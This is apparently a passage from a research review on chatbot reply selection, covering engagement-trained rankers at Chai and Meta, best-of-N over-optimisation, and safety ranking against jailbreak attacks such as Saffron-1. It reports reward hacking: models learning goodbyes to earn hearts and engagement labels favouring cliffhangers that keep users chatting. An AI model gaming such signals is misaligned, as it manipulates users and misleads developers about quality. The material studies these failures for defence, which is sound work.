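- **Predicted user scores.** Alexa users could rate the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. A simple model learned to predict that score, and its predictions then adjusted the network.
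- **REINFORCE.** This method used recorded conversations. It made choices more likely if they had appeared in highly rated conversations, and gave no credit for a reply that drew a negative response.
- **REINFORCE with predicted scores.** This version replaced the users' real scores with predicted ones.
- **Q-learning.** This method values a choice partly by what tends to follow it. It practised on simulated conversations built from recorded ones, with the crowdworker-trained network supplying the rewards.

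The sixth method was a fixed rule that used the reply from Amazon's question-answering service if there was one, and otherwise a reply from a template bot called Alicebot. About 200 users rated each method in the first experiment. The margins are 95% intervals.

| Method | User score | Messages per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 31.8 ± 6.0 |
| Crowdworker ratings | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 34.9 ± 8.1 |
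| Predicted user scores | 2.74 ± 0.21 | 27.8 ± 5.1 |
| REINFORCE | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 37.5 ± 7.2 |
| REINFORCE with predicted scores | 2.84 ± 0.23 | 34.6 ± 11.6 |
| Q-learning | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 30.3 ± 4.6 |

Q-learning scored 0.29 points higher than the fixed rule, with a margin of error of about 0.30. The team called the difference significant on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than the usual two-tailed test. Q-learning was also the best of five attempts, which makes it more likely that its lead was due to chance.

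Two more experiments compared only Q-learning and REINFORCE. In one, with about 600 users each, REINFORCE scored 3.06 and Q-learning 2.92. In the other, with about 300 each, REINFORCE scored 3.03 and Q-learning 3.06. The average difference across all three experiments, weighted by precision, was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of 0.13. Despite their similar scores, the methods favored different replies. REINFORCE relied heavily on Alicebot's safe, generic replies, while Q-learning more often chose newspaper comments and search results.

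In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) count REINFORCE's later scores as an improvement over the other methods' scores in the first experiment. In their longer report, they warn against such comparisons because the users changed from week to week. For example, fewer children probably used the bot after the school holidays. The researchers never tested the fixed rule again, so Q-learning's result in the first experiment is the only good evidence that learned ranking beat it.

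When crowdworkers rated single replies, the network trained on such ratings averaged 2.63 and the fixed rule 2.25. This lead disappeared with live users, although the test was too small to rule out a modest gain. One likely reason is that the crowdworkers overrated generic replies, which are acceptable once but tiresome when repeated. Much of the research on ranking relies on ratings of single replies, which can hide this problem.

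Longer conversations weren't clearly better either. REINFORCE had the longest conversations but scored no higher than the fixed rule, while Q-learning had the highest score and the second-shortest conversations. Serban and colleagues suggest that some long conversations came from frustrated users repeating themselves. With Q-learning, users rated conversations of fewer than ten messages 3.46 on average, compared with 2.60 for 10 to 19 messages and 3.31 for 40 or more. But these averages leave out everyone who gave no rating, and people who quit in annoyance were probably less likely to give one.

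### Chai: labels from user behaviour

Chai's app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels. The system usually sampled four replies, and a reward model chose which one to show.

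No annotators labelled the training data. The researchers took 50 million partial conversations from the app and used what people did next as the label:

- **Continuing.** A reply counted as good if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. If that number was two, the last two replies in every conversation counted as bad.
- **Retrying.** A reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button to get a different one.
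- **Star ratings.** The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. About 84% of the ratings were four stars, so they carried little information.

To test a reward model, the researchers randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without it and compared conversation lengths, usually over a 12-hour period. The most promising reward models went on to a 30-day trial, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. Retention here is the share of users who come back on a given day after their first conversation. The table shows changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

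| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

If 100 out of 1,000 users would have come back on day 30 without a reward model, about 130 would come back with the best one. The label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. If the margins are standard errors, the gap in retention between the first two labels is about twice its standard error, so their order could still be due to chance, but the 30% gain is far too large to be.

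Irvine and colleagues also tried a second generator, Pygmalion, which is GPT-J with different fine-tuning. They measured conversation length for all four combinations:

| Generator | No reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chai's GPT-J | baseline | +36.9% ± 2.9 |
| Pygmalion | +16.4% ± 2.7 | +54.3% ± 3.1 |

Selection lengthened conversations by more than twice as much as the change of generator did, and the two gains nearly add up.

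Increasing the reward model from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters raised the gain in conversation length from 28.0% to 32.8%. More training data helped more, with each tenfold increase adding about 11 percentage points.

Generating more candidates also lengthened conversations, by 6.9% with eight candidates and 13.6% with 16, compared with four. But each second of added delay shortened conversations by about 3%, so eight candidates would lose their advantage if generating and ranking them took a little over two seconds longer. The researchers kept to four candidates because of the cost and the delay. They report gains in conversation length of up to 70% in their abstract, but the largest gain in their results tables is 51%.

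### Reasons for staying

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and both used the same generator, so the extra retention must come from selection, including any delay it added. People were also using the app for their own reasons over a month, so this is better evidence of real behaviour than a crowdworker's opinion of one reply.

Nobody rated the chosen replies in the Chai trial for quality or safety. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer and come back because they find the chatbot engaging. The trial can't separate this from other possible reasons to keep talking, such as flattery, a story left on a cliffhanger, or misunderstandings so frequent that people have to repeat themselves.

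The labels make some of this likely. When a reward model is trained on whether the user continues the conversation, a goodbye that ends it is always labeled a bad reply. Suppose a user says they need to sleep before an exam, and the candidates are "Good luck tomorrow, sleep well" and "Wait, I was about to tell you a secret." The user is more likely to answer the second, so the reward model will tend to score it higher.

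The measure of conversation length also leaves out the heaviest use. About 1.2% of Chai's conversations ran to more than 500 messages and 0.1% to more than 5,000. These would make the average unstable, so the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. That is statistically reasonable, but it excludes the users for whom overuse is the most obvious concern. It would also exclude a conversation that reply selection extended from 90 messages to 110.

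Another Chai study found that safety and retention don't always rise together. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) trained one model on all the corrections users had suggested to its replies, and another on only the safe ones. An automatic classifier gave the first model an average safety score of 45.7% and the second 70.2%. Retention was 27.6% above the baseline for the first model and 20.6% above it for the second. Adding a moderation layer to the first model raised its safety score to 62.2% and its retention gain to 34.5%. Lu and colleagues give no group sizes or margins of error, so these differences are only suggestive.

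*SAGE* (2026) defends retention as a measure of benefit. It describes Ash, a mental health chatbot whose developers choose between system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) by comparing how many users return the next day. People who used Ash more also improved more on PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. That doesn't show that extra use caused the improvement, since people Ash wasn't helping may have stopped using it. Before comparing retention, the developers exclude any prompt that makes Ash less safe or more flattering, much as LaMDA filtered candidates before ranking them.

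### Training a model to earn hearts

Meta tried a different signal in its Meta AI assistant, the heart or "love" reaction that users can give a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these reactions. Unlike Chai, they then used the predicted score to train the generator itself, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. For each training prompt, the generator produced four candidates and learned from the best one.

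The researchers randomly assigned users to one of three versions, which differed only in the weight on the love score. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on love | Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

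Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to one more heart for roughly every 3,600 replies. The 9.7% increase is barely distinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats prompts as independent although many must have come from the same users.

Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye. In one example, the version with the highest weight answered gibberish with a warm farewell each time the user sent it. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Chai's continuing label would instead push a model towards keeping people talking.

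A more accurate predictor probably wouldn't have prevented the drop in helpfulness scores. Across ten earlier models, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in love reactions. Love reactions did increase, while helpfulness scores fell. Han and colleagues also found that the predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

Selection alone could produce a similar number of farewells. If 0.72% of an unchanged generator's replies contain "bye", and the ranker always scores those replies highest, then choosing from four independent candidates would produce a "bye" 2.8% of the time, which matches the rate for the version with the highest weight on love. With 16 candidates, it would be about 11%.

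Meta's later work on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger had a similar problem with a different score. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained successive models mainly on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply, and used best-of-N selection to build some of the training data. In week-long randomised tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The exception, version 12, reduced engagement per active user by 2.9% and had started overusing emojis, even though a reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users. The team now treats a win rate above 65% on its own reward model as a warning sign.

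## Best-of-N experiments: when more candidates help and when they hurt

With a perfect ranker, an extra candidate could only improve the chosen reply or leave it unchanged. Real rankers overrate some replies, and each extra candidate is another reply that might be overrated. In several experiments, quality rose and then fell as the number of candidates (N) grew. Most of this evidence comes from single instructions and mathematics problems, so it applies to conversation only indirectly.

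### What a perfect ranker could achieve

If the ranker always agrees with the judge about which of two replies is better, and no two replies tie, the best of N candidates beats one fresh reply from the same generator with probability N/(N + 1). The candidates and the fresh reply are N + 1 draws from the same generator, so each is equally likely to be the best. The fresh reply therefore wins with probability 1/(N + 1), and the best candidate wins the rest of the time. With 16 candidates, the best one wins with probability 16/17, or about 94%.

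| Candidates | Chance of beating one fresh reply | Drift from the generator, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 nats |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 |

Each row takes four times as much sampling as the one above it. The first step adds 30 percentage points to the win rate, and the last adds about one.

Ties lower these figures. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that N/(N + 1) is an upper limit on the win rate. If a generator had only two possible replies, equally likely, a single reply would tie with the best of a million candidates about half the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the best of the million would win about 75% of the time. Questions with short factual answers come closest to this case.

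Measured win rates are much lower than the ideal. People preferred the answer WebGPT's ranker picked from 64 candidates to a single answer 68% of the time, against an ideal of 98.5%. Some of the gap comes from the ranker's mistakes, and some from disagreement among people, which no ranker can fix. Even a poor ranker would reach the ideal figure if it also graded the results. The same circularity made Anthropic's harmlessness scores weaker evidence.

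### Measuring drift

Best-of-N changes which replies users see, even though the generator stays the same. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the generator writes reply y with probability π(y), and best-of-N shows it with probability π_N(y), the divergence is the average of

log(π_N(y) / π(y))

over the replies that best-of-N shows. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a system showed only the best quarter of the generator's replies, in their usual proportions, each would be four times as likely as before and the divergence would be log 4, or 1.39 nats. A small divergence suggests that the system keeps most of the generator's other abilities.

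To calculate the divergence for best-of-N, let u be the share of the generator's replies that a given reply beats. For a single sample, every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best of N falls below a value t only if all N candidates do, which has probability t^N. Its density is therefore N × u^(N−1), and this is also the ratio inside the logarithm. The average of log u for the best of N is −1/N, so the divergence is

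log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, this gives 1.84 nats.

The formula is exact only if u is continuous, meaning that no single reply has a measurable probability and the same reply never comes up twice. Beirami and colleagues show that for language models it is an upper bound, though researchers had long treated it as exact. The error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely reply. If δ is one in a million, the error at N = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats. In the example with two possible replies, however, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases.

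### Why the top score can mislead

A candidate may get the top score because it is good or because the ranker overrates it, so the effect of adding candidates depends on the kind of mistakes the ranker makes. The table shows the quality of the chosen reply for three hypothetical rankers, in standard deviations above an average single reply. It assumes quality follows a bell curve.

| Candidates | Perfect ranker | Random errors | Overrates one reply in 500 |
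|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.71 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 2.06 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.44 |

The ranker with random errors adds noise to every score, and the noise varies as much as quality does. On average, only half of the winning reply's lead in score reflects higher quality. More candidates still help, but less than they would with a perfect ranker.

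The last ranker is perfect except for one reply in 500, which it always scores highest although its quality is only average. Such a reply turns up among 16 candidates about 3% of the time and among 1,000 about 86% of the time. As the number of candidates grows, the quality of the chosen reply therefore peaks and then falls, while its score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, which means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality gets worse. Meena's loss of sensibleness at 400 candidates fits this pattern.

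### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing this curve with human judges would take a very large number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treating its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A generator then wrote replies to a wide range of instructions, a small reward model picked a reply to each, and the large model scored it.

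If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

d × (α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon errors offset the gains. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), or about 1,400 candidates, but 16 candidates already give 79% of the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run with 60,000.

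Larger reward models and more training data raised peak quality and reduced the decline after it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Gains measured with a weak generator may therefore shrink when a developer switches to a better one.

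Reinforcement learning against the same reward models also led to over-optimisation. It moved much further from the original generator than best-of-N did for the same improvement, but reached a higher peak true score.

Gao and colleagues blame the decline mainly on replies unlike those in the ranker's training data. For example, a ranker that has learned to favour longer answers may keep scoring them higher even when the extra length no longer helps. No people judged the replies, so the experiment can't detect flaws in human judgement, such as choosing an answer that only looks right.

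*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) comes closer to conversation, using opening messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations, some about code or mathematics. A generator with 4 billion parameters wrote 8,192 replies to each of 128 test messages. The judge was again a reward model, with 70 billion parameters, and the rankers trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons.

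For each ranker, the researchers found the N that gave the highest true quality. The gain at that N grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and 500 times as many comparisons raises that square root by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns from extra data diminish rapidly under either one. The trend persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

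Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit from a simplified model in which quality follows a bell curve. The gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given message. With plenty of data and 16 candidates, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, close to the 1.77 in the table above. With little data, the second term is the smaller one, and sampling more candidates can't raise the limit. The formula implies that the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

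### Choosing more cautiously

A ranker can be accurate on average and still badly misjudge rare replies, because rare replies hardly affect the average. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what this means for best-of-N. Let ε be the ranker's typical error on the generator's ordinary replies, on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and let C measure how rarely the generator writes the replies one would want. Leaving out constants, best-of-N falls short of the ideal choice by at most

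C × log(1/ε)/N + √N × ε

As N grows, the candidates are more likely to include a good reply, which shrinks the first term, but also a badly overrated one, which increases the second.

Even with the best N, the worst-case shortfall is around ε^(2/3), whereas a better method can reduce it to around ε. If ε is 0.01, the shortfalls are roughly 0.05 and 0.01. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N does this badly, but they also show that it comes close to the ideal when the generator gives a reasonable probability to every reply worth showing. In practice, the best N varies from one message to the next, and an operator can't observe it directly.

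Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't always show the candidate with the top score. It gives each reply a weight of

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

and shows replies in proportion to their weight times their original probability. The operator chooses β, which sets how cautious the system is, and the system calculates λ so that the average weight is 1. Suppose a generator has four equally likely replies with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. With β = 0.2, λ is 0.47, and the system shows them 54%, 29%, 17% and 0% of the time. Best-of-N with many candidates would almost always show the first. Because no weight can exceed a fixed limit, a rare, overrated reply stays rare however many candidates the system draws.

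On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the cautious method's held steady. The method has a smaller advantage over best-of-N when N is well chosen. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the method is too conservative because it holds back unusual replies whether or not the ranker is likely to be wrong about them.

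Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual replies. They train a small network on ordinary replies from the generator to predict the reward model's internal activity. Its predictions are accurate for similar replies and poor for unusual ones, so its error indicates how unusual a reply is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward score and shows the candidate with the highest result.

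They tested the method on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trying up to 512 candidates. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at 512. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks.

| Candidates ranked by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
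| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Reward score minus the penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the only set that supplied training data for the small network. On the other two, the system did best without using the reward model at all. The reward model scored answers to those problems unreliably, and the penalty only partly corrected for this.

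Some of the improvement may come from formatting. The instructions specified a format for the final answer, and familiar replies tended to follow it. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 even though it didn't follow the format, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

The researchers expect the method to work for safety too, but they tested it only on reasoning problems. A familiar solution to a mathematics problem is often correct, but favouring familiar replies in conversation could bring back early chatbots' tendency to answer "I don't know". A hostile message might also make every reply unfamiliar, in which case the penalty would barely distinguish between them.

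### Predicting which ranker will choose well

A better ranker postpones over-optimisation, so developers need a way to compare rankers before using them. *RewardBench 2* tests reward models on 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. In most of the tests, the model must score the one good reply above three others, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The researchers tested whether these scores predict real performance by having 113 reward models choose among 16 candidates on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the average result of its choices was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

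The benchmark separates good rankers from bad ones more reliably than it orders the good ones. One reward model that scored 68.7 on the benchmark produced an average task result of 52.4, while another that scored 60.0 produced 53.6. A model that the researchers trained on reversed preferences scored 6.1 and produced 20.8.

A reward model that ranks candidates well may still work poorly for training. Of the 17 reward models that the researchers also used for reinforcement learning, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, gave the best results when choosing among candidates. But training with it raised the generator's average score, on a slightly different set of tasks, only from 54.1 to 54.5, while several models with lower benchmark scores raised it to about 60. The main reason seems to be that the top scorer was built from a different language model than the generator. Reinforcement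 learning results can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a ranker.

The researchers deliberately used a weak generator. With stronger ones, so many of the 16 candidates were correct that the choice of ranker mattered much less. This supports Gao and colleagues' finding that better generators gain less from selection, at least on tasks the generator can already do. None of the seven task sets measured safety or long conversations, so the 0.87 correlation is weak evidence of how well a ranker chooses safe replies in a chat.

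### Stopping when a candidate is good enough

Best-of-N always shows something, even if every candidate is bad. A preference model can't detect this situation reliably, because it learns only which of two replies is better. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject all the replies they see. If R is a reply's score, and rejecting everything has a fixed score of 0, the probability that the annotator picks reply i is

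e^R(i) / (1 + the sum of e^R over all the replies)

If two replies score 1 and −1, the annotator picks the first 67% of the time, the second 9%, and neither 24%. A positive score now means that people would rather have the reply than no reply, whatever the message was, so the same threshold can be used for every message.

The system then samples in small batches. With a limit of 32 candidates, it might write 16 and show the best if its score passes a threshold. Otherwise, it writes 16 more and checks the best of all 32. If that also fails, it can show a fallback reply or pass the conversation to a person.

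The threshold stays at 0 when the goal is speed, but rises with the number of candidates when the goal is reliability, because a larger set is more likely to contain a bad reply with a mistakenly high score. Rho and Lee set the higher threshold using messages for which the generator rarely writes anything acceptable. If 95% of single replies to these messages score below 0, the threshold for 16 candidates is the score that only 0.3% of single replies exceed. The best of 16 then passes about 5% of the time (0.997^16 ≈ 0.95), the same rate as a single reply with a threshold of 0.

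The test was very small. A generator with 270 million parameters was supposed to write positive continuations of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier with added random noise stood in for the annotators. With ordinary best-of-N, going from one candidate to 32 improved average quality but raised the number of unacceptable replies that the ranker scored as acceptable from 104 to 210.

The table compares three systems with a limit of 32 candidates. Each system's counts add up to 2,000, although the paper describes 1,000 test prompts.

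| Method | Acceptable replies passed | Unacceptable replies passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 1,539 | 210 | 251 |
| Batches, rising threshold | 1,053 | 63 | 884 |
| Batches, threshold of 0 | 1,510 | 225 | 265 |

The rising threshold let through 147 fewer unacceptable replies, a 70% reduction, but also 486 fewer good ones. This might be a sensible trade for a medical chatbot that can hand over to a nurse, but it would be a poor one for casual conversation.

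Setting the threshold to 0 cut the average time per reply from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds but led to slightly more mistakes. The method should work in conversation if annotators can reliably identify unacceptable replies, but judging whether a film review sounds positive is much easier than judging a reply about someone's health or relationships.

### The cost of more candidates

Sampling 16 candidates takes slightly less than 16 times as much compute as sampling one, because the system needs to process the conversation only once. Adding a separate ranker as large as the generator brings the total to about 32 times the compute of a single reply, or about 18 times if the ranker is a tenth of that size. The unfamiliarity penalty of Yu and colleagues adds about as much compute as the reward model.

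The delay needn't grow as much. If the operator has enough hardware to generate all the candidates at once, the user waits for the longest one and then for the ranker. If the system generates them one after another, the wait could be 16 times as long. Chai found that each extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

Sampling candidates in batches saves computation on easy messages but adds delay on hard ones. If 70% of messages stop after the first batch of 16, a system with a limit of 32 generates about 21 candidates per message on average. The other 30% need a second batch, so users wait longest for replies to the messages the generator handles worst.

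A system could also write replies one at a time until one passes a threshold. If a share w of replies pass, this takes 1/w attempts on average, or 5 if a fifth pass and 100 if 1% do. Without a cap on attempts, a difficult message could take a lot of computation. According to Beirami and colleagues, this approach raises the score more than best-of-N for the same computation, but drifts further from the generator for the same win rate.

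Other methods reduce computation by dropping weak candidates partway through or by generating fewer candidates for easy messages. A system can also choose among several continuations after each block of text instead of waiting for complete replies. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally gives a similar balance of score and drift with about a tenth as many candidates.

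## Saffron-1 and cost-aware selection: safety ranking on recent models

Current models already refuse most harmful requests, so a ranker has less to improve. Extra candidates still help when a request is borderline and the same model sometimes refuses it and sometimes answers. They also help when an attack has defeated the model's safety training, which is the case Saffron-1 (2025) addresses. In its main test, Saffron-1 cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 41%. Another method, cost-aware selection, subtracts a penalty for estimated harm from each candidate's helpfulness score. In its best-known result, 95% of replies were safe, compared with 61% for an older system, but almost all of that improvement came from better training.

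### How often the candidates differ

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label varied for 18% to 28% of requests. For the rest, all 20 replies got the same label, usually refusal, so choosing among them would have changed little. Some of the variation came from labelling errors.

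The replies varied most on requests where people disagree about what counts as harm. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same label. This was true of 89% of the requests for copyrighted text and none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

A model that nearly always refuses harmful requests can still comply occasionally. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, without special attack wording. Manual inspection found at least one harmful reply for about 42% of the requests. Single-pass generation shows the user any harmful reply it produces, whereas a good safety ranker would usually choose a harmless candidate instead.

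### The cost of checking partial replies

Best-of-N scores only finished replies, whereas a tree search scores partial replies as the model writes them, drops the worst and continues the others. Because tree search often works well for mathematics problems, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried it for safety in *SAFFRON-1*. Their generator was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has safety training, and their reward model was Llama Guard 3 1B, a safety classifier about an eighth the size of the generator.

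The researchers used a known attack that defeats the generator's safety training. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations, best-of-N cut the attack's success rate to about 50%. With the same computation, two kinds of tree search left it at about 70% and 80%. One of them was a beam search guided by the reward model. Considering four continuations at each step instead of two cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 56%, but raised the computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Judging from the percentages, this first test seems to have used only about 32 prompts.

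Tree search takes a lot of compute because an ordinary reward model scores one text per run. To compare ten possible next tokens, the system has to add each one to the partial reply and run the reward model ten times. A search that keeps 8 partial replies, considers 10 next tokens for each and writes 32 tokens needs about 8 × 10 × 32 = 2,560 runs of the reward model, compared with 32 for best-of-32.

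### How Saffron-1 searches

Saffron-1 uses what Qiu and colleagues call a multifurcation reward model. It processes a partial reply once and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each score predicts how safe Llama Guard would rate the text if that token came next. In the example above, this reduces 2,560 runs to 256.

The search repeats four steps for each new token:

1. The system starts with N partial replies.
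2. For each one, the generator supplies the plausible next tokens, using top-p sampling's rule with p = 0.8.
3. The multi-branch model runs once on each partial reply and scores those tokens.
4. The system pools all the extended replies and keeps the N with the highest predicted safety.

Suppose N is 2 and the partial replies are "You could" and "I would". The first might continue with "start", scoring −2, or "never", scoring 3. The second might continue with "advise", scoring 2, or "suggest", scoring 1. The system keeps "You could never" and "I would advise".

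DIRECTOR also scores every possible next token at once, but its safety scores come from an extra layer in the generator. Saffron-1 leaves the generator unchanged and follows several partial replies at a time.

To train the multi-branch model, Qiu and colleagues ran Llama Guard on partial texts from Anthropic's published conversations, which gave them 4 million scores. Each example trains the model on the score of only one token, the one that came next in the text. Tokens that never occur in those conversations get unreliable scores, so the search excludes them. Most predictions fall within one point of Llama Guard's score, on a scale from about −10 to 10. The system also saves computation by storing and reusing the work for any opening that several partial replies share.

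### Attack success rates

The main test used two sets of harmful prompts. Each method used the same average computation as best-of-32, and replies were limited to 32 tokens.

| Method | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search with reward model | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
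| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Plain best-of-N therefore still greatly improves safety once an attack has defeated the model's training, and Saffron-1 improves it further. On HEx-PHI, Saffron-1 needed about 60 trillion operations to cut the attack success rate to 40%, while best-of-N needed about 190 trillion. Widening the search from 1 partial reply to 64, the largest width tested, cut the rate from 82.7% to 33.6%.

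If each candidate independently had an 89.7% chance of being unsafe, all 32 would be unsafe on only 3% of prompts, but Best-of-N failed on 58%. Either the ranker missed many safe candidates or, more likely, the attack made nearly every candidate unsafe on some prompts and fewer candidates unsafe on others. Saffron-1 can do better because it steers the reply away from harm before the candidates are complete.

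These results are hard to apply to a real assistant because replies were limited to 32 tokens, or about 25 words, and a reply that starts safely can turn harmful later. Qiu and colleagues also don't name a separate judge. If Llama Guard both guided the search and graded the replies, the attack success rates are probably too low.

Training may work better than Saffron-1 against this attack. Qiu and colleagues found that 77% of replies from DeepAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist the attack, began with the same refusal, which they criticise as repetitive. If those replies were all safe, the attack succeeded against DeepAlign at most 23% of the time, compared with 41% for Saffron-1. This is only an estimate, because they don't report DeepAlign's rate.

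Saffron-1's published replies are more varied, and some are more helpful. One suggests a crisis line to a user asking about suicide. Others are odd, such as one where the model calls itself "a professional ethics enthusiast". The search ranks continuations by safety alone, as Anthropic's 2022 ranker largely did, so it does not favor helpful answers over evasive ones. The paper's only evidence of quality is selected examples. It does not measure helpfulness or test the method on harmless requests.

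### A penalty for estimated harm

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, rank finished candidates by helpfulness and harm together. Each candidate's score is

r − λ × max(0, c − d)

Here r is the reply's predicted helpfulness, c is its estimated harm from 0 to 1, d is the harm limit, and λ is the weight of the penalty. A reply with estimated harm below the limit is not penalized.

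Suppose a user asks how to stay awake on a long night drive, and the limit is 0.5. The replies and numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Estimated harm | Score, λ = 10 | Score, λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Pull over for a short nap when you feel drowsy." | 6.0 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B. "Drink four energy drinks before you set off." | 7.5 | 0.55 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| C. "Borrow a friend's prescription stimulants." | 9.0 | 0.90 | 5.0 | −7.0 |

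With no penalty, C ranks first. At λ = 10, B ranks first even though it is over the limit, because its lead in helpfulness is larger than its penalty of 0.5. At λ = 40, A ranks first. A hard veto at 0.5 would remove B and C, so the system would also show A.

As with Sparrow's formula, a system using this penalty can select a reply that is slightly over the limit, and it always selects a reply, even when every candidate is over the limit.

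### Selection or training?

Pandit and colleagues compared their own model, CS-RLHF, with one trained with Safe RLHF, the earlier method that also judges helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They sampled ten candidates from each model for each of 80 prompts, and a human expert judged the highest-scoring candidate from each set. In another test, people judged single replies from models trained in the same two ways.

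| Training | Safe, one reply | Safe, best of 10 | Safe and helpful, one reply | Safe and helpful, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 61% | 59.2% | 55% |
| CS-RLHF | 93.6% | 95% | 90.3% | 91% |

CS-RLHF leads by 34 points with ten candidates and by 30 points with one, so training explains nearly all of the lead. The remaining 4 points could easily be chance, because with 80 prompts the 61% figure alone has a margin of error of about 11 points. The two tests also used different prompts, so selection could have a small benefit that these results don't show.

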